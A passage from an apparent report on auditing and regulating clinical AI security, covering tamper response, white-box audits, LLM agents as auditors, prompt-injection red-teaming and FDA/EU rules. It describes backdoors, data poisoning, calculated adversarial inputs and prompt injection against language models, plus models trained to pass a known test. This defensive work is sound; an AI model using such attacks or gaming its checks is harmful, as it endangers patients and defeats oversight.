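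Staff should copy the model file, settings and logs before the vendor reinstalls anything, because reinstalling could destroy the evidence. They can then use old fingerprints and replay results to find the last date on which the product was known to be unchanged. If that was six months earlier, about 10,000 X-rays are in doubt, and rereading them at 100 a day would take 100 working days. Radiologists could use a second model to set priorities. If its results differed from the first model's on 4% of the X-rays, they could reread those 400 within four days and then continue with the rest, starting with scans that the suspect product had classified as normal.

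The hospital should also tell the vendor and the relevant authorities what it found. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting even the errors that staff caught before they caused harm, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. The hospital can rehearse the plan by switching the product off for an hour on a planned day and restoring a known version. This tests whether the department can work without the product, but not whether anyone would recognise when to switch it off.

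### What white-box access adds

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Liu and colleagues say that commercial secrecy rarely allows access to a model's code and weights, and that submitting new cases provides most of the benefit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the system itself. It adds that an AI model is easy to query repeatedly and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access.

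The usefulness of black-box testing depends largely on whether the auditor is looking for accidental errors or deliberate attacks. Accidental errors occur on ordinary patients, so an auditor who submits enough ordinary scans will find the common ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only for inputs like those tested, and an attacker can choose different ones.

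An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate the most damaging faint change to a scan, which shifts the model's score far more than random noise of the same strength. A product could therefore pass every random-noise test and still fail a white-box test, which uses the weights. The auditor can also use the weights to search for hidden triggers and to compare two versions of the model, checking whether an update the vendor called minor changed more than expected.

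An audit can't guarantee that a model is clean, because a dishonest vendor can in theory plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. But most of the other attacks in this report are cruder, and white-box tests would give an auditor a better chance of catching them. A vendor that won't give its weights to every customer could let one independent assessor test them on its premises and send the results to every hospital that uses the product.

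### An audit carried out by AI agents

Few hospitals employ anyone who can program these tests, so AI agents might help. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, tested three language models on this task. Each agent received the file of a small clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions, and had to program four tests, combine the results into one score and write a report.

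The tests measure resistance to a gradient attack, resistance to membership inference, calibration, and how far inputs must move towards a patient with the opposite diagnosis before the prediction changes. Each result lies between 0 and 1, and the total is

score = 100 × (0.35 × gradient + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × distance).

Six models needed auditing: three that classified breast tumours and three that predicted deaths in intensive care. Reference results for four of them show how the score works. The boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had adversarial training.

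| Model under audit | Gradient attack | Membership inference | Calibration | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast tumours, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, boosted trees | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

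Each agent audited all six models three times, for 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude, $8 with GPT-4.1 and $27 with GPT-4o. In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o stopped before writing a report. In another, it got all four results right but added them up to 34.8 instead of 56.8. A hospital could have caught that mistake by recalculating the total.

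Eighteen successes in 18 runs would normally be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%, but these runs provide less evidence because they repeat the same six tasks. The instructions also contained the steps of each test, so the experiment measured whether an agent could follow a specification, not whether it could find an unknown flaw. None of the four tests checks for poisoning.

The score comes from another preprint by Eniolade, and nobody has validated it independently. A total of 80 or more means "production", the best of three verdicts. A model could get this verdict even if the gradient attack reduced its AUROC from 1 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The formula would still give it half marks on that test, and perfect results on the other three would bring its total to 82.5. A hospital should therefore look at each result separately. The membership result is also an average,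 so it can look good even if a few patients' data are badly exposed.

Decision trees have no gradient, so the agents calculated the attack on a substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the boosted trees may have scored a perfect 1.000 either because they resisted the attack or because the substitute was too different from them for the attack to work.

The hospital with the chest X-ray product could not run this audit because it has no readable model file. The method would also need changes for neural networks, since all six models were small and used tables of numbers, and the intensive care models had only eight inputs. A hospital with its own risk score could try the approach cheaply, but it should check where the data go. Although the agents' commands ran in an isolated container, everything they printed went to the language models, which ran on their makers' servers.

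### Red-teaming language models

A fixed list of tests suits a product that turns an X-ray into a score, but people can say almost anything to a language model. Auditors therefore use red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for any way to make the system misbehave. Several prompt injection studies from 2025 and 2026 are red-team exercises, and hospitals can learn from them when planning their own audits.

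Testers should run each conversation with and without the attack, as Lee and colleagues did, to tell the attack's effect from ordinary errors. They should also grade the harm of each answer, as the MPIB benchmark does, so that a few dangerous failures stand out among many trivial ones. Finally, they should test the whole product. A test of Doctronic's language model alone would have missed the false dose in the stored note, because the fault was in the software around the model. Mindgard chooses which results to publish, so its reports don't show how common such flaws are.

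Testers also have to repeat their attempts, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If an attack works 10% of the time, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. Testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The hospital should keep every successful attack and replay it after each update, as it does with the reference X-rays. All of this should happen on a test copy with invented patients, particularly if the product can send messages or place orders.

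A red team that finds no flaws may have lacked skill or time. Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the flaws. Its 10 flaws would then put the total at about 20. The teams found 16 between them, which would leave about four. The true number is probably higher, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

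### How many hospitals check their models

Many hospitals don't consistently do even the ordinary checks. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed 2024 survey data on whether hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and for bias, and monitored them after installation. Among hospitals that used such models, 46.7% did all three for most or all of them, while 32.6% did none of the three for most of them. Of the second group, 28% were already using generative AI.

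The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited to take the survey responded. None of the three checks concerns tampering, so the figures don't show how many hospitals carry out security audits. The number is probably much smaller, because a hospital that doesn't measure its model's accuracy is unlikely to be replaying a reference set every week.

Hospitals now have more AI to audit. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. Of the hospitals that used AI for images, 73% got all their tools for this from sources other than their record-system vendor. A hospital that asks only that vendor about security would therefore often miss its imaging AI tools.

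Liu and colleagues note that an audit requires both clinical and computing skills, which medical training rarely combines. They cite a recommendation from the Australian and New Zealand radiologists' college that imaging departments appoint a suitably trained radiologist to audit their AI regularly. The radiologist could manage the reference set and review the errors, but would need help from IT security staff to check file integrity, access rights and logs.

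Hospitals that use the same product could share much of the cost of auditing it. One well-equipped group could question the vendor, run the altered-input tests and arrange white-box access for an assessor. Each hospital would still have to check its own files, scanners and logs, and rehearse switching the product off, because an intruder may have attacked only that hospital.

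## What regulators and health-sector bodies require

A vendor can refuse to show its security tests to a hospital more easily than to a regulator. In the United States, the FDA can keep a medical device off the market until the manufacturer shows that the device is reasonably secure. This authority leaves large gaps, because much of the AI that hospitals use is not legally a medical device, and Congress wrote the binding security rules for connected devices in general rather than for attacks on trained models.

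### Clinical software that the FDA does not regulate

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, general wellness, and the storage or display of certain data. Congress has also excluded some decision-support software, which recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. This last exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the chest X-ray product in the audit example would be a device.

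The condition about independent review matters for opaque models because a doctor can't review the weights of a neural network. Post hoc explanations can be wrong, though a vendor might argue that they give the doctor enough to review.

The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent changes to its decision-support policy as "somewhat deregulatory". Under the 2022 policy, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In January 2026 the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, so tampering could be harder to notice.

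According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026. Yet Richwine and colleagues found that most US hospitals were using generative AI in 2025. The FDA had almost certainly not reviewed the language models in those hospitals as devices, so it had not checked how well they resist prompt injection.

Models that hospitals build for their own use are another gap. The main security law applies to whoever submits a device to the FDA, and a hospital that trains a risk score on its own records and doesn't sell it normally submits nothing. HIPAA's Security Rule requires US hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient data and control access to it, but not to test models for tampering.

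### Section 524B

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers anyone who uses one of the main routes to market for a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the ability to connect broadly, and includes devices with a USB port used only for servicing because somebody could connect them to the internet through it.

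The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must issue patches on a regular schedule, and must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must supply a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

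Section 524B does not mention particular attacks, and its duties only partly address attacks on models. A bill of materials could reveal that a product contains a public model later found to have a backdoor, if the manufacturer lists the model as a component, but it would not show who labelled the training images. The duty to issue patches also works better for ordinary software flaws. The FDA treats a patch as a change to the device's code, but a manufacturer that discovers poisoned training data has to find the bad examples, retrain the model and validate it again, and hospitals might have to do without the product for months.

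A device authorized before March 2023 comes under section 524B only if the manufacturer later makes a change that requires a new submission.

### The FDA's current security guidance

On February 3, 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on how manufacturers can meet these duties. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used its procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications to match the guidance to a new regulation on quality management. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA considers security when it decides whether a device is safe and effective, so a manufacturer that ignores the guidance needs another good way to meet the law.

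The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit the results of several kinds of test. In fuzz testing, software sends a product large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. Code analysis looks for flaws such as passwords written into the program. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the product. Their report should state how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, how and for how long, and what they found. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year.

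These tests would catch many of the weaknesses that let an intruder replace a model file or intercept a scan. They are less suited to finding weaknesses in the model itself. Fuzz testing would probably miss a model's weakness to faint changes in its input, because it uses malformed or random inputs rather than calculated ones. Code analysis can't find a backdoor in the weights, because a tampered model runs on the same code as a sound one. A penetration tester with the weights could calculate an altered input, but only if the manufacturer included this in the scope of the test.

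The guidance also recommends that manufacturers analyse how an attack could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. A manufacturer could apply the same analysis to one poisoned model used at hundreds of hospitals.

The FDA's advice on updates is harder to reconcile with the evidence on poisoning. The FDA lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" among the changes unlikely to affect security, and manufacturers can submit much less documentation for these. Retraining a model on new data seems to fit this description, since it changes the weights but can leave everything else the same. Retraining is also when poisoned examples get in. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns, but a problem with the new training data may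 not be known.

A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model, such as retraining, and how the manufacturer will assess them. The Congressional Research Service explains that changes consistent with the plan can then go ahead without another application. This lets manufacturers correct drift quickly. To help protect against poisoning as well, the plan would need to cover who can add training examples and how the manufacturer checks them.

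### The 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025, the FDA addressed attacks on models in draft guidance for manufacturers of AI-enabled devices. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists seven risks that the draft's security section covers: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, model evasion (altered-input attacks), data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Model inversion means inferring details from a model, according to the National Law Review. Overfitting, bias and drift often arise without an attacker, but an attacker may be able to cause or exploit them.

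Other parts of the draft would help a reviewer look for tampering, although the FDA's main concern there is accuracy. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe a model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. It also recommends that they state where they obtained any pretrained model, what data it was trained on, how they set thresholds, and how the released version differs from the one they tested. This information would cover much of what a hospital auditor has to ask a vendor.

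The FDA's draft guidance suggests validating a device at three or more geographically separate US sites and reporting results for subgroups of patients. The FDA acknowledges that models are relatively opaque to users, and that people may not be able to understand the variables a complex model relies on. It discusses this as a reason a model might work badly for some patients. The same opacity would also help an attacker, and tests at three sites could still miss a hidden trigger.

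In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as a draft, not for implementation. The agency had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The B-list is for guidance that the FDA intends to publish as resources permit (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that AI guidance was among the priorities for the following fiscal year. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal duty.

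Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points manufacturers to AAMI CR515:2025 for guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a product, where and how, before choosing tests.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. The FDA reasons that nobody can test every input a language model might receive, so it suggests evaluating generative AI-enabled devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic clinical use.

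Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. This exchange may be sensible for ordinary errors, which show up as more patients use the product, but it would be a poor one for backdoors, which benchmarks and small samples can easily miss.

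The FDA acknowledges that manufacturers often know little about the outside models they build on. A company that licenses a language model through an online service may have only black-box access to it. The FDA would then have to get evidence about poisoning from the model's developer, which it may not deal with directly.

### European and British rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An AI-enabled medical device counts as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

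Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original text set the date at August 2, 2027, and the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2, 2028 at the latest in the Omnibus, a package of amendments. For now, manufacturers have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to specify the security measures a product needs from the hospital's network. It doesn't mention attacks on AI models.

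Another part of the AI Act does require adversarial testing. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to carry it out and document the results. A hospital's note-writing tool may be built on such a model, but the developer tests for large-scale dangers to society, and those tests may not show whether planted text can make the tool leave a drug out of a summary.

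In Great Britain, medical software comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate concerns about attacks on clinical AI. Stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents took effect in June 2025. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a conference in Boston, British and US regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

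### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

Health-sector bodies advise hospitals on the AI they already use, whether or not it is a medical device. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, protect its data, monitor each tool after installation and report safety problems confidentially. Confidential reporting could be the most useful of these measures against an attack, because it would let hospitals pool evidence.

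In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which health care companies work with the US government on security, announced a planned series of AI security guides covering training, security operations, governance, medical device design and supplier risks. The guides are not binding, but a hospital can require a vendor to follow a recommendation by writing it into their contract.

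### Whether any rule requires adversarial testing

Abtahi and colleagues argue that current regulatory frameworks fail to require AI security audits of vendors, supply chain verification or adversarial testing. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that rules "rarely" require such testing.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Attacks on models that it names | What the manufacturer has to show | Status in October 2026 |
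|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Anyone who submits a cyber device to the FDA | None | Plan for vulnerabilities, secure processes, list of software components | In force |
| FDA security guidance | Nobody; it advises manufacturers | The recommended tests are for software in general | Results of fuzz testing, code analysis and penetration testing, among others | Current |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Nobody | Poisoning, evasion, inversion or theft, data leakage | How it has dealt with these risks; description of the model and its data | Draft when last checked in July |
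| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality | Measures against these attacks, where appropriate | Not yet applicable to devices |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Device manufacturers | None | Software development that includes information security | In force |

None of the binding rules in the table explicitly requires adversarial testing of medical models with poisoned data or altered inputs. The FDA's guidance is not binding, so it cannot require such testing either. A notified body may well expect test results once Article 15 applies, since it is hard to show that a defence works without attacking it.

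The claim about the supply chain is too broad, because section 524B already requires a list of software components, which is a partial but mandatory check. Abtahi and colleagues cite three FDA documents, dated 2017 to 2023, but none is the agency's security guidance. They correctly state that the AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, but this could leave readers unaware that Article 15 names the attacks the paper describes.

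### What manufacturers have to disclose

The FDA recommends that manufacturers give users a list of software components, a description of the device's logs, instructions for secure installation and the date security support ends. A hospital can use this information to plan its own audit. The penetration test report goes to the FDA, but the guidance doesn't include it in its examples of information for users, so a hospital may not see it.

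The public record contains even less, because the FDA's summaries leave out most of each submission, as Carey reported. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask each vendor for the original test reports, and should not assume that nobody ran the tests just because no results were published. Vendors have a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they could share them under a confidentiality agreement.

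### The case for mandatory testing

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require adversarial tests before a device reaches the market, including tests of resistance to poisoning. They also want continued monitoring for signs of poisoning and a way to report suspected manipulation.

The argument for requiring security testing before approval is largely that a regulator can demand white-box evidence, which a hospital rarely gets. A single test would also serve every customer. Without a rule, a vendor that pays for thorough testing may lose sales to a cheaper competitor, because hospitals can't easily tell the two products apart.

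According to FDA guidance, manufacturers can sometimes leave a defect unfixed because its effects are small or unlikely, but they may have to fix such a defect if an attacker could exploit it. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails on one faintly altered scan in a million.

### Cost, delay and unsettled methods

The cost of testing varies greatly with the attack. The attack on pathology models by Wang, Yang and colleagues needed only minutes on one graphics card, so even a small company can afford a basic altered-input test. Searching a large model for an unknown trigger takes far more work, and an independent assessor, documentation and repeated tests after each update would add to the cost. Fixed costs also burden a start-up more than a large manufacturer.

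Delayed access to useful tools can also harm patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework could cause such delays and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, and its letter concerns generative AI in general, not adversarial testing.

Suppose a product helps a hospital find four more cancers a year than its radiologists would find alone. Delaying the product by three months to test for backdoors would mean missing one of those cancers. The backdoor in the earlier example causes 3.2 extra misses a year, or 16 over five years of use, so the delay would be worthwhile only if there were more than about a 6% chance that the product had such a backdoor and that the test caught it. There is no evidence that backdoors are anywhere near that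 common. But the manufacturer could run most of the tests while waiting for clinical validation results, so testing would add little or no delay.

The hardest objection to answer is that the methods are unsettled. No practical test can rule out every backdoor, and a manufacturer that knows the official test in advance can train its model to pass. Hospitals might then trust a certificate more than they should. This is a good argument against a simple pass mark, but a weaker one against testing. Altered-input tests, signed model files and records of who supplied the training data are mature enough to require now. For trigger searches, regulators could ask manufacturers to report what they tried and found, as the FDA already recommends for penetration tests, and let them choose the method.

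The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA had been considering exempting several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification. Section 524B applies when a manufacturer makes a submission, so exempt devices would not have to meet its premarket security requirements either. A duty to test would also not cover them if it depended on the same submission. Congress or the FDA could avoid this by attaching the duty to the sale of the device.
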